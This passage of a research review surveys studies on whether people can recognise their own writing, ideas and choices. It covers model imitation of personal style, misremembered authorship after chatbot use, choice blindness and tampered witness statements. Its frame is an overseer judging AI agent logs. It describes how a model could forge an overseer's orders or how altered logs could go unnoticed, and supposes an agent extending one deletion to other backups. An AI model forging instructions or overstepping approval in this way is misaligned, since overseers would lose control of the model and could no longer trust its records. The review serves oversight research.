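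Models may imitate most people less successfully than these rates suggest. The researchers chose the 100 reviewers because their styles were unusually consistent, and the models imitated consistent writers more successfully. Distinctive writers were not reliably easier or harder to imitate. A determined forger could also succeed more often than these rates suggest by generating many versions and keeping the best. In their survey of earlier work, Gupta and Ishihara mention more strategic attacks that fooled verification software up to 78% of the time.

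### Fine-tuning on a person's writing

Models imitate much better after fine-tuning than from a prompt alone. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared the two methods on 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood, Haruki Murakami and Zadie Smith. They recruited 28 human experts, nearly all graduates or students of creative writing programmes, to imitate the authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. Each expert received twenty excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

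Three language models received the same materials as a prompt. The researchers also bought the books of 30 living authors and fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, separately on each author's works, leaving out the passage the model would later imitate. On average, fine-tuning used 583 times as much text as prompting.

The 28 experts and 131 lay readers then compared human and AI imitations without knowing which was which, and no expert judged their own work. For questions about style, they also saw the author's original passage. Three experts or five lay readers judged each pair, and the majority decided.

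| Judges | Question | Preferred the prompted AI | Preferred the fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Which is better written? | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Experts | Which is closer to the author's style? | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay readers | Which is better written? | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Lay readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 47.3% | 80.0% |

The change among experts is very large, and experts agreed with each other moderately well about style. Lay readers agreed with each other only slightly, so their percentages are weaker evidence. The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is also imperfect, because the prompted texts came from three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned texts came from one model and 30 authors.

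These percentages aren't comparable to Gemini's 32.5%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's judges chose the closer of two imitations of an author, one by a model and one by another person. The researchers left out the author's real text because judges might have read it or found it online. An 81% preference therefore shows that the fine-tuned model usually beat a skilled human imitator, which it could do without writing anything the author would accept as their own. Gupta and Ishihara's software instead applied a fixed standard, which the selected reviewers' genuine texts all met.

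The amount of text probably explains much of the remaining difference. Three product reviews contain few examples of anyone's rarer writing habits, while an author's complete works contain thousands. Fame could also have helped, since language models are usually trained on much text by and about well-known authors. But the prompted models had the same advantage, and experts still preferred the human imitations.

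Many overseers who have never published a novel have years of messages a model could learn from. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, fine-tuned a small open model on ordinary people's message histories for less than $5 of computing. With 500 examples per person, it imitated them about as well as the best model the researchers prompted, and it improved with more examples. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, used ten years of one volunteer's private messages. They found that fine-tuning mainly helped a model match the volunteer's tone in everyday chat, while letting it look up old messages mainly helped it give the volunteer's opinions. The most convincing systems combined the two.

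### How well people judge their own style

Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on self-judgement in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*. They asked whether people can edit a model's draft until it sounds like them. The 81 participants in their analysis each chose six personal writing tasks from a list of eight that included wedding vows, an apology and a eulogy. Participants did two tasks alone. For the other four, they listed some details, a language model turned these into a draft of about 150 words, and they edited it for at least two minutes to match their style.

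After each task, participants rated on a five-point scale how well the text captured their style. The researchers also used a style embedding to measure how similar each edited draft was to the participant's unaided writing and to the model's writing. They report differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

Editing made the drafts more similar to the participant's own writing (g = 0.55) and less similar to the model's (g = −0.41). It also brought the drafts closer to the participant's style than to other people's, so participants weren't just making the text sound more human. Some participants replaced "cozy" with "comfortable" or cut flowery phrases, and others added clichés of their own.

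The edited drafts were still much closer to the model's style than to the participant's unaided writing (g = −1.43). They were also more similar to other people's edited drafts than to the participant's own unaided texts (g = 1.14). Participants didn't seem to notice, since they rated their edited drafts and their unaided writing as equally representative of their style (g = 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.19, so any difference is probably small).

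Participants rated the edited drafts as more like their own writing than the unedited ones (g = 0.56), and their ratings correlated weakly with the software's measurements (r = 0.24). They appear to have noticed the obvious differences in style and missed or ignored the rest. Baumler and colleagues suggest that many people look for a few well-known signs of AI writing, such as long dashes or the word "delve", and overlook other signs.

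The software could also be counting features that people don't regard as part of their style. It had only two unaided texts per person for comparison, and they came from different tasks. Someone may write a eulogy differently from an apology, so the measurements probably understate how well people recovered their own style.

Participants also knew which texts they had edited, and some may have felt that a draft sounded more like them because they had worked on it. The study doesn't measure a false-alarm rate, because participants weren't asked to tell their own writing from a forgery and the model wasn't trying to imitate them. It does show that people can feel a text sounds like them even when most of its wording comes from a model. An overseer who edits a chatbot's draft and sends it would have good reason to call the result their own, though they might not remember later that a chatbot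 was involved.

### People who know the writer

Several researchers have tested imitations on the writer's friends instead. For *IMPersona*, Shi and colleagues built imitations of 12 people and recruited 114 of their acquaintances. Each acquaintance chatted by text for three minutes with either the real person or a model, then said which it was. They mistook the best fine-tuned model for the real person 44% of the time and the best prompted model 25% of the time. They correctly identified the real person in only 71% of chats.

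Treating these averages as one judge's scores gives a d′ of about 0.7 for the fine-tuned model and 1.2 for the prompted one. Acquaintances could tell the fine-tuned model from their friend, but not well, even though the researchers revealed the answer after every chat. The prompted models were detectable because they sounded too polished or enthusiastic, and the fine-tuned ones because they jumped between topics. The models date from 2024, so current ones could be harder to detect.

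Knowing the writer did help people identify the real reply in an experiment by Guo and colleagues. They showed seven acquaintances and five strangers a volunteer's real reply to a question, mixed with replies from five imitation systems, and asked them to rank the replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written each one. The acquaintances ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation. The strangers, who had read only a short profile, ranked one system's replies above the real ones. However, the experiment involved only one volunteer and a small model.

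In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), people chatted with two players at once, a friend and an imitator of that friend. When the imitator was another friend, they correctly identified the friend being imitated in 17 of 30 rounds. When it was a model with access to ten years of one researcher's messages, they identified the researcher in 13 of 20. Neither score is reliably better than guessing, though with so few rounds, the study could have missed a moderate ability. People who chose wrongly were still 72% sure on average, compared with 86% for those who chose correctly.

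In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, the columnist Hanania asked his readers to pick his real essay from three versions, two of them written by AI models. He did this with two essays, and about 600 people answered each time. They chose correctly 67% of the time for one essay and 47% for the other, while guessing would give 33%. Regular readers did no better than others. The volunteers knew that two of the versions were fake. A commercial detector classified all six texts correctly.

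None of these experiments measures self-recognition, and a writer could be better or worse than a friend at spotting an imitation. The writer may remember what they wrote, and they know their own opinions and plans. But a friend has spent years reading the writer's messages as a recipient, while the writer was thinking about what to say. The tasks also differ, because Shi and colleagues' participants could ask questions and follow up on odd answers, and they were choosing between a friend and an AI. An overseer looking at a log has one finished message, and if the overseer didn't write it, another person may have.

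### The missing test

Experiments in which writers try to pick their own text from among imitations are hard to find. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tests whether ten language models, rather than human writers, can identify whether they produced a passage.

Hanania's comments on the AI essays written in his voice suggest what a writer might notice. One essay used the word "unhinged", which he says he would never use. Another mocked people who couldn't name three Salvadoran cabinet ministers, though Hanania can't name one himself. Only someone familiar with what Hanania knows could notice the second clue. But he already knew the essays were fake when he commented on them, which makes flaws much easier to find.

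A proper test would use messages that people had sent as part of their normal work, since they might remember a text written for an experiment unusually well. Several weeks later, each person would see some of these messages one at a time, mixed with imitations from a prompted model and a fine-tuned one, and with colleagues' messages on the same subjects. The researchers would need to exclude any imitations that copied whole sentences, or count them separately.

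For each message, the person would say whether it was in their style, whether they had sent it, and how sure they were. As in the test suggested for voice clones, some imitations should be based on things the person really said, and others on plausible things they never said. Here, the things they really said would be reworded. People who recognize their style but don't remember the message would accept both kinds as their own equally often. People who remember the content would accept the reworded messages more often, even if the style was slightly off.

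Friends and verification software should judge the same messages, because without that comparison a participant's good score would show only that the imitations were poor. The messages should range from one line to a full page. The experiment would also need many participants, because someone who recognizes 80% of their own messages on average will often score anywhere from 70% to 90% on a test with only 20 of them.

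### How little style fits in one line

Length matters because almost all the evidence on style comes from longer texts. Wang and colleagues' samples averaged 300 to 600 words, and Gupta and Ishihara's about 700. *Know Thyself?* cites earlier research in which longer texts made authorship easier to determine. In the all-human rounds of Wellyanto and colleagues' game, the real friend typically sent 23 messages of about seven words each, or some 160 words in total, and the judges couldn't reliably identify the friend.

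"Delete the old backups" contains no contractions, dashes or exclamation marks, so in the earlier example its list would be (0, 0, 0). The distance formula would then divide by zero. A real style embedding would still produce a number, but a threshold based on 700-word reviews would not help interpret it.

A one-line instruction gives the overseer only a few cues, such as the lower case, the missing greeting, and "delete" instead of "remove". Many people write instructions this way, and a model can copy all three cues from a single example. One line is also too short to show the repetition that can expose an imitation in conversation. Friends in Wellyanto and colleagues' study became suspicious when the model opened three messages with "Yo bruh" or kept using the same pair of emojis.

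An unfamiliar style is also weak evidence of forgery. People write differently on a phone, dictate messages, and let software correct or draft them. An overseer who usually types in lower case might reject their own order because their phone capitalized it.

A short order contains little style to judge, so an overseer who says it "sounds like me" is probably responding to what it asks for. A model with access to the overseer's old messages can imitate the content of their orders too, as Guo and colleagues found with opinions. An agent that manages someone's files and email may already have that access.

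## Remembering which words and ideas were yours after working with an AI

People can lose track of what they contributed to a piece of work even when nobody has imitated them and every record is genuine. For example, someone overseeing an AI agent who typed "delete the old backups" at its suggestion may later remember giving the order but not whose idea it was.

### A week after working with a chatbot

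Zindulka and colleagues tested this kind of memory on 184 adults in the US and UK. Each participant worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans, and listed five ideas for each problem, using one to three keywords per idea. They thought of the ideas alone for half the problems and got them from a chatbot for the other half. They then produced a sentence about each of the 40 ideas, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot. When they used the chatbot, they could paste its text and delete parts of it, but they couldn't type anything.

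About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, without the original keywords and mixed with 20 sentences they had never seen. They said whether they remembered working on each sentence. If they did, they also said whether the idea and the wording had come from them alone or with AI support, and how sure they were of each answer. At the start of this session, only 18 participants guessed that it would test their memory of the earlier work.

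| Source of idea | Source of wording | Recognized the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the wording | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Self | about 98% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Self | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Self | AI | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

These percentages are a statistical model's predictions for a typical participant, so they are more useful for comparing conditions than as raw scores. In the raw data, participants recognized 86.9% of their sentences and correctly identified the source of 65.8% of the ideas and 72.8% of the wordings. The paper gives 97.6% for recognition in the all-human condition, but that is also the lower bound of its confidence interval, and the odds ratios imply about 98.3%.

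When participants had put an AI's idea into their own words, they later claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time. They correctly credited the AI only 37.7% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

The paper reports its effects as odds ratios, which can make them look larger than they are. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. The odds of correctly remembering whose idea it was were about 12 when participants did everything themselves and 0.6 when they only worded the AI's idea. That is an odds ratio of 0.05, which the paper describes as a 95% drop in the odds, although accuracy fell by 55 percentage points. When the AI worded a participant's own idea, the odds ratio was 0.14. If the two effects had just multiplied together, people would have done very badly when the AI supplied both the idea and the wording. But there was also an interaction that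 multiplied the odds by 45.3, so they were about a third of what they were when participants did everything themselves.

The pattern was milder for remembering the source of the wording. The ratio was 0.35 when only the idea came from the AI and 0.37 when only the wording did, with an interaction of 5.90. For recognizing the sentence at all, the ratio was 0.61 when people used the AI for the idea and 0.30 when they used it for the wording. The interaction was 0.67, so recognition was even worse when they used the AI for both.

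### Judging the idea by its wording

Signal detection theory offers another explanation for the poor results on mixed work. People were about equally able to tell their ideas from the AI's whoever had written the sentence, but they were much readier to say "mine" when the wording was their own. In sentences they had worded themselves, participants said the idea was theirs for 92.4% of their own ideas and 62.3% of the AI's. In sentences the AI had worded, they said so for 64.0% of their own ideas and 20.7% of the AI's. If these averages are treated as one person's scores, d′, which measures the ability to tell the two apart, is about 1.1 for sentences participants had worded and 1.2 for sentences the AI had worded.

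Participants seem to have used the wording as a clue to where the idea came from. This clue helps when the same party supplied both, but misleads when one party supplied the idea and the other the wording. It was also the most obvious clue available, because the test showed only the finished sentence. Participants could have used the topic instead, since all five ideas for a problem came from the same source, but few mentioned doing so.

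Zindulka and colleagues recommend that people who have to rely on memory do a task either entirely with AI or entirely without it. This should help, but perhaps only because the wording becomes a reliable clue to whose idea it was. People wouldn't necessarily remember having the idea any better.

### Sentences nobody had worked on

Participants also said they remembered working on 27% of the sentences they had never seen. This false-alarm rate was 18% for problems that were new to them and 39% for problems they had worked on. The researchers had tried to make the unseen sentences on those familiar problems distinctive by putting a proper name in each, as in a proposal to deploy "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp". Participants also had some incentive to answer "no", since doing so let them skip the remaining questions about that sentence.

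When asked about their strategies, a few participants said they had treated brand names, technical terms or very creative ideas as signs of AI help. The brand names were probably those in the unseen sentences. Someone who knows they used a chatbot can easily explain unfamiliar text by assuming the AI wrote it. An overseer could accept an instruction they never gave for the same reason, particularly if it concerned a subject they had discussed with the agent.

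### Confident and wrong

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they had worded an AI's idea, their confidence about its source averaged 80 out of 100, although they were usually wrong. More confident answers in this case were slightly less accurate (r = −0.09). When the AI had worded their own idea, confidence and accuracy were unrelated. Confidence was a better guide when either the participant or the AI had supplied both the idea and the wording, but the correlations were still only about 0.23.

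For wording, more confident answers were more accurate in all four conditions, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.28. At the end, participants estimated how many answers they had got right. On average, their estimates were 12% too high for ideas and 6% too high for wording. These percentages are relative to the actual score, so someone who got 50 answers right and overestimated by 12% would guess 56.

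### Separating memory from guessing

People could name the right source by guessing, since there were only two to choose from. Zindulka and colleagues therefore fitted a multinomial processing tree, a model that divides an answer into steps and estimates a probability for each. The probability that a person recognizes a sentence they worked on is *d*, and the probability that they remember the source of a sentence they recognize is *s*. If they don't remember the source, they guess "AI" with probability β and "myself" with probability 1 − β. The probability that they claim to remember a sentence they never saw is *f*.

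| Step | Ideas | Wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the sentence (*d*) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Remembering the source (*s*) | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Guessing "AI" when the source is forgotten (β) | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Accepting an unseen sentence (*f*) | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Suppose someone recognizes 100 sentences that were based on their own ideas. According to the model, they remember the source of 39 of the ideas and guess for the other 61. When guessing, they answer "myself" 57% of the time, which adds about 35 right answers and brings their score to 74 out of 100.

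The same person also recognizes 100 sentences based on the AI's ideas. They remember the source of 39 of these ideas too, and guess "myself" for about 35 of the rest. Across both sets, they answer "myself" about 109 times, but only 39 of those answers come from memory. The other 70 are guesses, half of them wrong, and someone reading the answers couldn't tell the guesses from the memories.

Even 39% may be too high. The model counts every correct answer that wasn't a guess as memory, including any that came from recognizing a chatbot's style. More than half of the participants said they had used cues such as tone, grammar or length. The researchers argue that style can't explain most of the results, because participants identified the source of wordings far more accurately than people usually identify AI text. But people in that comparison were judging strangers' writing, while these participants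 only had to tell a chatbot's sentences from their own.

The model also uses the same probabilities for all four conditions, so it can't show whether using AI weakened people's memory for sources or mainly changed how they guessed, although the researchers present it as validating their results. They report that it failed to capture how answers varied from item to item, and advise reading its probabilities as averages.

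### Why people claim ideas they have worked on

Psychologists studied similar mistakes long before chatbots, under the names cryptomnesia and unconscious plagiarism. In an experiment Brown and Murphy introduced in 1989, people in a group take turns suggesting answers, then each tries to recall only their own. Participants claimed other people's ideas in 3% to 9% of cases, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018). Hollins, Lange and colleagues point out in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (2016) that participants had to give a fixed number of answers. Some of these claims may therefore have been knowing guesses.

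People can also mistake a computer's words for their own. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles. They later claimed more of the computer's words as their own than Brown and Murphy's participants had claimed of each other's.

People mistake other people's ideas for their own much more often after improving them. In Perfect and Stark's *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (2012), groups of four suggested unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. Participants then wrote three improvements to some of the ideas, imagined others, and left the rest alone. A week later, they tried to recall the ideas they had originally suggested, and could leave blanks. Other people's ideas made up 15.6% of what they recalled from the ideas they had left alone, but about 36% of what they recalled from the improved ones. In another experiment,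 about student life, the share rose from 26.8% to about 41%. Both experiments were small, with 27 and 29 participants completing them.

Imagining ideas helped people remember their own about as much as improving them did, but only improving them led people to claim more of other people's ideas. Familiarity alone therefore can't explain the mistake. It also doesn't seem to depend on personal relevance, because people claimed as many ideas after improving them for an older person as after improving them for themselves. Perfect and Stark use the source monitoring framework to propose that improving an idea takes the same kind of mental effort as having one, and that people later mistake the memory of that effort for a sign that the idea was theirs.

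Putting an AI's keywords into a sentence takes similar effort, which would explain why people claimed the ideas they had worded as their own. An overseer who refines an agent's proposal over several messages might be even more likely to claim it. In earlier work that Perfect and Stark review, improving ideas twice led to up to 13 times the usual number of false claims. *When elaboration leads to appropriation* (Stark, Perfect and Newstead, 2005) found that paying people to avoid the error didn't remove the effect.

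The effort of producing something also makes it easier to remember. *The generation effect* (2007), a meta-analysis of 86 studies, found that people remember material they generated better than material they only read, by 0.40 standard deviations on average. This fits Zindulka and colleagues' finding that participants recognized nearly all the sentences they had written themselves, even when the idea was the AI's, but fewer of those they had pasted. Outside the experiment, people often rewrite a chatbot's draft, which may help them remember it better but also make them more inclined to think it was theirs from the start.

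People also credit their own ideas to others. Hollins and colleagues found that participants listed their own ideas when asked for a partner's more often than they listed a partner's ideas when asked for their own. In an earlier experiment they review, this pattern reversed for ideas that participants had improved. In the chatbot experiment, people claimed most of the AI ideas they had worded, and credited the AI with 36% of their own ideas when it had done the wording. An overseer could therefore mistake an instruction they came up with for the agent's idea because the agent wrote it up.

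### Signing a text without having written it

People can also put their name to a text they know they didn't write. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people produce postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and post them on a website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves. For the others, they edited up to 30 words of a draft by GPT-3, chose one of three drafts, or accepted a single draft unchanged.

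Participants generally said the three AI-written postcards should belong more to the AI than to them. Yet only six or seven of the 30, depending on the method, mentioned the AI when they filled in the author's name. Being able to edit the draft didn't reliably increase their sense of ownership. In Baumler and colleagues' experiment, however, people could edit freely and felt that their edited drafts captured their own style.

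The form seems to have made a large difference. When Draxler and colleagues gave another 96 people a ready-made postcard and a list of possible authors that included the AI, 71 credited the AI. They credited a fictional human ghostwriter called Sasha somewhat more often, 79 times. How much people felt a text belonged to the AI was only weakly correlated with whether they named the AI as an author (0.24). Some regarded the AI as a tool that needed no credit, "just like we don't mark that we used Word or Google Docs".

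Both experiments took place in 2022, before publishers such as *Nature* had issued rules about crediting AI, and signing a postcard had few consequences. People may be more careful now, or when the stakes are higher. Still, a person's name on a text is weak evidence that they wrote it, since they may have added it out of habit or to take responsibility for it. The name in an instruction record is even weaker evidence if the software adds it automatically.

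### Who gave the instruction?

When a person oversees an AI agent, different parties may propose, write and approve an instruction such as "delete the old backups". If the agent proposes the deletion and the person types the instruction, the person may later remember the idea as their own. If the person has the idea and the agent writes the instruction, the person may remember the idea as the agent's. The person may not remember the instruction at all if the agent proposed and wrote it and they only clicked "approve".

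These predictions come from brainstorming tasks in which people handled dozens of ideas in one session. An order to delete a company's data should be easier to remember than one of those ideas, though a routine approval might not be. None of these experiments tested how well people remember approving something, even though approval is what authorizes an agent to act. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* describes experiments in which people claimed to have performed actions they had only watched. An overseer who watched an agent work might make the same mistake. However, the proposed explanation is that observers mentally simulate another person's movements, which may not happen when they watch software.

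So when the agent asks "did you give this instruction?", the overseer may not clearly remember. They could truthfully say "yes" because they approved the deletion, or "no" because the idea wasn't theirs. If the agent only needs to know whether it had permission, the approval is enough. Who had the idea matters if the agent treats the instruction as evidence of what the overseer wants, and deletes other backups because the overseer "asked for" the first deletion. The overseer had only agreed to the agent's suggestion, but by then they may remember making it themselves.

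## Altered records of what you said, wrote or chose

In the chatbot experiments, people judged genuine records of their own work. But a record can also change after a person makes it. Suppose the overseer typed "archive the old backups", and an intruder or a software fault later changed "archive" to "delete". The log would still have the right date and most of the right words, so the overseer would have to notice the one wrong word.

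For twenty years, psychologists have secretly altered people's choices, questionnaire answers and witness statements, shown them the altered versions and counted how many changes they challenged. These experiments come closest to the situation of an overseer who sees a false agent log, which nobody seems to have tested.

### Swapped choices

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced the term choice blindness. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid both face down, slid one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to give the participant the photograph they had rejected.

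Participants objected at once to 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. This figure includes swaps that came after a person had already caught one, unlike the main figure in the same laboratory's speech experiment. Adding everything people reported in interviews afterwards raised the total to at most 26%. Participants noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. They noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they objected to no more than 27%.

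Most participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants were clearly confabulating, because they cited a feature that only the substituted face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fit only the face they had originally chosen. One participant, looking at a solemn face, said they had chosen the woman because she smiled.

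The researchers also described the trick as a hypothetical experiment and asked people whether they would notice it. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would notice. An overseer's belief that they would spot a tampered log is therefore weak evidence that they would.

The set-up made the swaps easy to miss, since people don't expect a photograph to change as it is handed across a table. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have noticed the swaps if they had been asked to look for them. The choices also had no consequences.

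Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar test with text. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Wu recruited 50 people online to make 20 such judgments each. After 10 of the judgments, a page showed participants the answer they had chosen and asked them to justify their choice. In four of those 10 cases, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

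Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected by this measure. The 95% confidence interval is 86% to 94%, but it should be wider because it treats the swaps as independent even though each person saw four of them. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected.

Many participants may not have had a firm preference. They agreed with the dataset's existing judgments only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Two mediocre chatbot answers are also easier to confuse than two things a person cares about.

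Wu then used language models to sort the justifications by comparing each one with both answers. The models were not told which justifications came with an objection, and Wu reports checking their work by hand.

| What the justification contained | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details from the swapped answer on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
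| Details from the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Only vague praise that could fit either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Only 21% of the justifications clearly defended the wrong answer. In one example, a participant chose between two explanations of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". They picked the one about the planet Venus, but the page then displayed the other, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

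More justifications fitted the original answer than the swapped one. Wu takes this as a sign of implicit memory: people's reasons still followed their real choice even though they hadn't noticed the swap. But some participants may have written their reasons from memory without rereading the page, and so never saw the swapped answer. Others may have noticed the swap and explained their real choice anyway. The experiment can't tell these explanations apart.

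If an overseer doesn't notice that an instruction was altered, the reasons they give for it may still reveal the change. Someone who confirms "delete the old backups" but explains that "we may need them for the audit" is probably remembering a different instruction. Vague reasons, such as "it seemed sensible", wouldn't help.

Wu also tried a version of the trick on 15 language models by telling each one that it had preferred the answer it rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, because their earlier choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When the earlier turn gave only the choice, without reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 52%.

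### Noticing without objecting

A person who doesn't object to a swap may still have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* with two computer experiments, one in which 41 people chose between colour photographs and another in which 23 people chose between women's faces. The computer swapped eight of each person's choices, each time showing the wrong picture for five seconds before asking for an explanation. At the end, the researchers revealed the trick, laid out all the pairs and asked participants to pick out the swapped ones.

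| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps people objected to at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Other swaps they picked out at the end | 83% | 29% |
| Genuine outcomes they wrongly picked out at the end | 3% | 9% |

Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they didn't report. This figure combines two experiments, and most of the unreported swaps came from the one with photographs. In the experiment with faces, which are more like the pictures in the original experiment, people had noticed only an estimated 29% of the swaps they didn't report.

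However, 29% is probably too low. In the final test of the experiment with faces, participants picked out only 53% of the swaps they had objected to aloud. Correcting for this and for wrong picks suggests that they had noticed about half of the unreported swaps. The correction assumes that people remember a swap equally well whether or not they objected to it, but objecting probably makes it more memorable. On the other hand, some participants may have worked out which pictures were wrong only after learning about the trick.

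The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened more for swapped pictures than for genuine ones, even when participants said nothing about the swap. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people had noticed these swaps. But in the experiment with faces, pupils also widened for swaps that participants neither reported nor identified later. Pupils may therefore respond to mismatches that people aren't aware of. An earlier group of researchers had attributed similar results to mental effort.

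Of the 13 participants who reported some swaps and explained why they hadn't reported others, 11 thought they had pressed the wrong key. Nine of the ten who never objected to a swap thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant was visibly surprised by the first two wrong pictures, saying things like "Huh? I did not choose that", but still gave reasons for choosing them.

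Objections became more common as the swaps accumulated. In the photograph experiment, only 10 of the 41 people objected to the first swap, although 31 correctly identified it at the end. An overseer who encounters a single altered instruction is like someone seeing their first swap, because neither has seen a pattern that would make them suspicious.

Other experiments also suggest that some people notice a swap but say nothing. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people in Singapore objected to 17% of swapped faces at the time. By the end of the task, 37.5% of them had objected to at least one swap, but 75% had reported one after the researchers asked whether there had been any problems. In Wu's experiment, nine of the 39 people who never objected later described the swap in a questionnaire.

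Wu argues that someone who notices the change but says nothing leaves the same record as someone who was fooled. The same is true when an agent stores only the overseer's "yes". But the remedies differ, because someone who has noticed may only need an easy and unembarrassing way to say so, while someone who hasn't noticed needs to see other evidence.

### Changes to a written statement

An overseer usually writes an instruction rather than choosing it from a pair, so experiments on witness statements are more relevant. In three experiments by Sagana and colleagues, 101 people in total watched a film of an assault at a bus stop, typed an account of it, then saved and printed the file. An experimenter secretly changed up to four details in the file. For example, a bystander's brown hair became red, and an attacker who had pushed the victim into the bus stop now pushed her to the ground.

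After a delay, participants reread their statements and an interviewer asked about ten details, including the altered ones. In a typical question, the interviewer reminded them that they had described the victim as of normal weight and asked for an estimate in kilograms. Participants had another chance to report changes in a questionnaire afterwards. The researchers altered only details that a participant had mentioned, and participants had described at least 97% of these correctly, so poor memory of the film at the time of writing can't explain why they missed changes.

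| Delay | Challenged while reading or in the interview | Also counting reports afterwards | Challenged in the interview, same three details only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 74% | 89% | 76% |
| 48 hours | 75% | 88% | 70% |
| One month | 37% | 54% | 47% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different figures for the one-month delay, 36% and 52%. The last column, calculated from the results for each detail, matters because the one-month experiment used slightly different changes from the others. Instead of altering a location, it claimed that the bystanders had walked away with their bicycles rather than riding them, and people noticed this only 10% of the time. Some of the fall from 75% to 37% therefore came from using a change that was harder to notice. For the three details that all the experiments shared, the fall was smaller but still large.

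Participants wrongly challenged only 23 genuine details across all three experiments, or about 4% if the interviewer asked each person about six. They accepted 25% of altered details within two days and 63% after a month. If false suspicions were equally common at each delay, d′, a measure of how well participants told altered details from genuine ones, fell from about 2.4 to 1.4, so they could still tell them apart to some extent after a month. However, the interviewer mentioned every altered detail, a prompt that people would not get from a log.

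Sagana and colleagues review two earlier experiments in which people gave spoken statements. In one, Christianson, Engelberg and Gustafson (2007) made six changes while transcribing participants' accounts of a mock crime, and told the participants to look for mistakes. Participants found 71.6% of the changes when they read the transcript aloud themselves, but only 15% when the experimenter read it to them.

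Van Bergen and colleagues (2010) also inserted new elements into people's statements. Participants detected 55% of the alterations after a day and 27.5% after two weeks, and those who distrusted their own memory accepted more of them. Invented additions are especially relevant to agents, because a false log may contain an order that the user never gave in any form.

People can miss an error in a record when someone reads it aloud to them. *‘This Is the Person You Selected’* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) describes a real case in which a British witness looked at a police lineup and said, "I think it's number six". The administrator wrote down seven, the suspect's number, and read the sentence back. Neither the witness nor the solicitor present objected. The defendant's solicitor found the error two years later while reviewing the tapes.

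People can also correct a false record without suspecting that anyone has tampered with it. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping, then asked them to mark how much they agreed with 20 statements about it. While participants were busy, an experimenter used hidden stickers to change three of their marks in front of them without their noticing. In the discussion that followed, participants corrected 61% of the altered answers and accepted the other 39%.

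Only eight of the 54 suspected tampering. The others who made corrections blamed themselves, and one said, "I was sloppy when I filled this out. I'm sorry!" The altered marks also influenced the corrections. In 64% of cases, the corrected mark was closer to the false answer than the original mark was, although the average difference was only about 8 millimetres on a 96-millimetre line.

An overseer might respond in the same way. They could see "delete", say "sorry, I meant archive", and save the backups without realizing that an intruder had changed the log. That would fix this order, but the intruder could still alter others.

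People may also endorse changes they know about. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers reviewed AI-written versions of their own paragraphs. In one experiment, some of the 669 writers got a warning that AI might distort their writing. Of those who got no warning, 23% edited the AI's version and 58% strictly preferred it to their own. The warnings didn't reliably change either figure.

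These writers knew that an AI had produced the text, so they weren't failing to notice a substitution. The researchers suggest that they may have accepted some distortion in exchange for clearer writing. Similarly, when an agent asks its overseer "is this right?", a "yes" may mean only that the overseer likes the wording.

### Remembering the altered version

An altered record can also change what a person remembers about the event it describes, an effect psychologists call memory blindness. *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (Cochran, 2015) describes the first experiment on it, which Cochran and others published with a second experiment in 2016.

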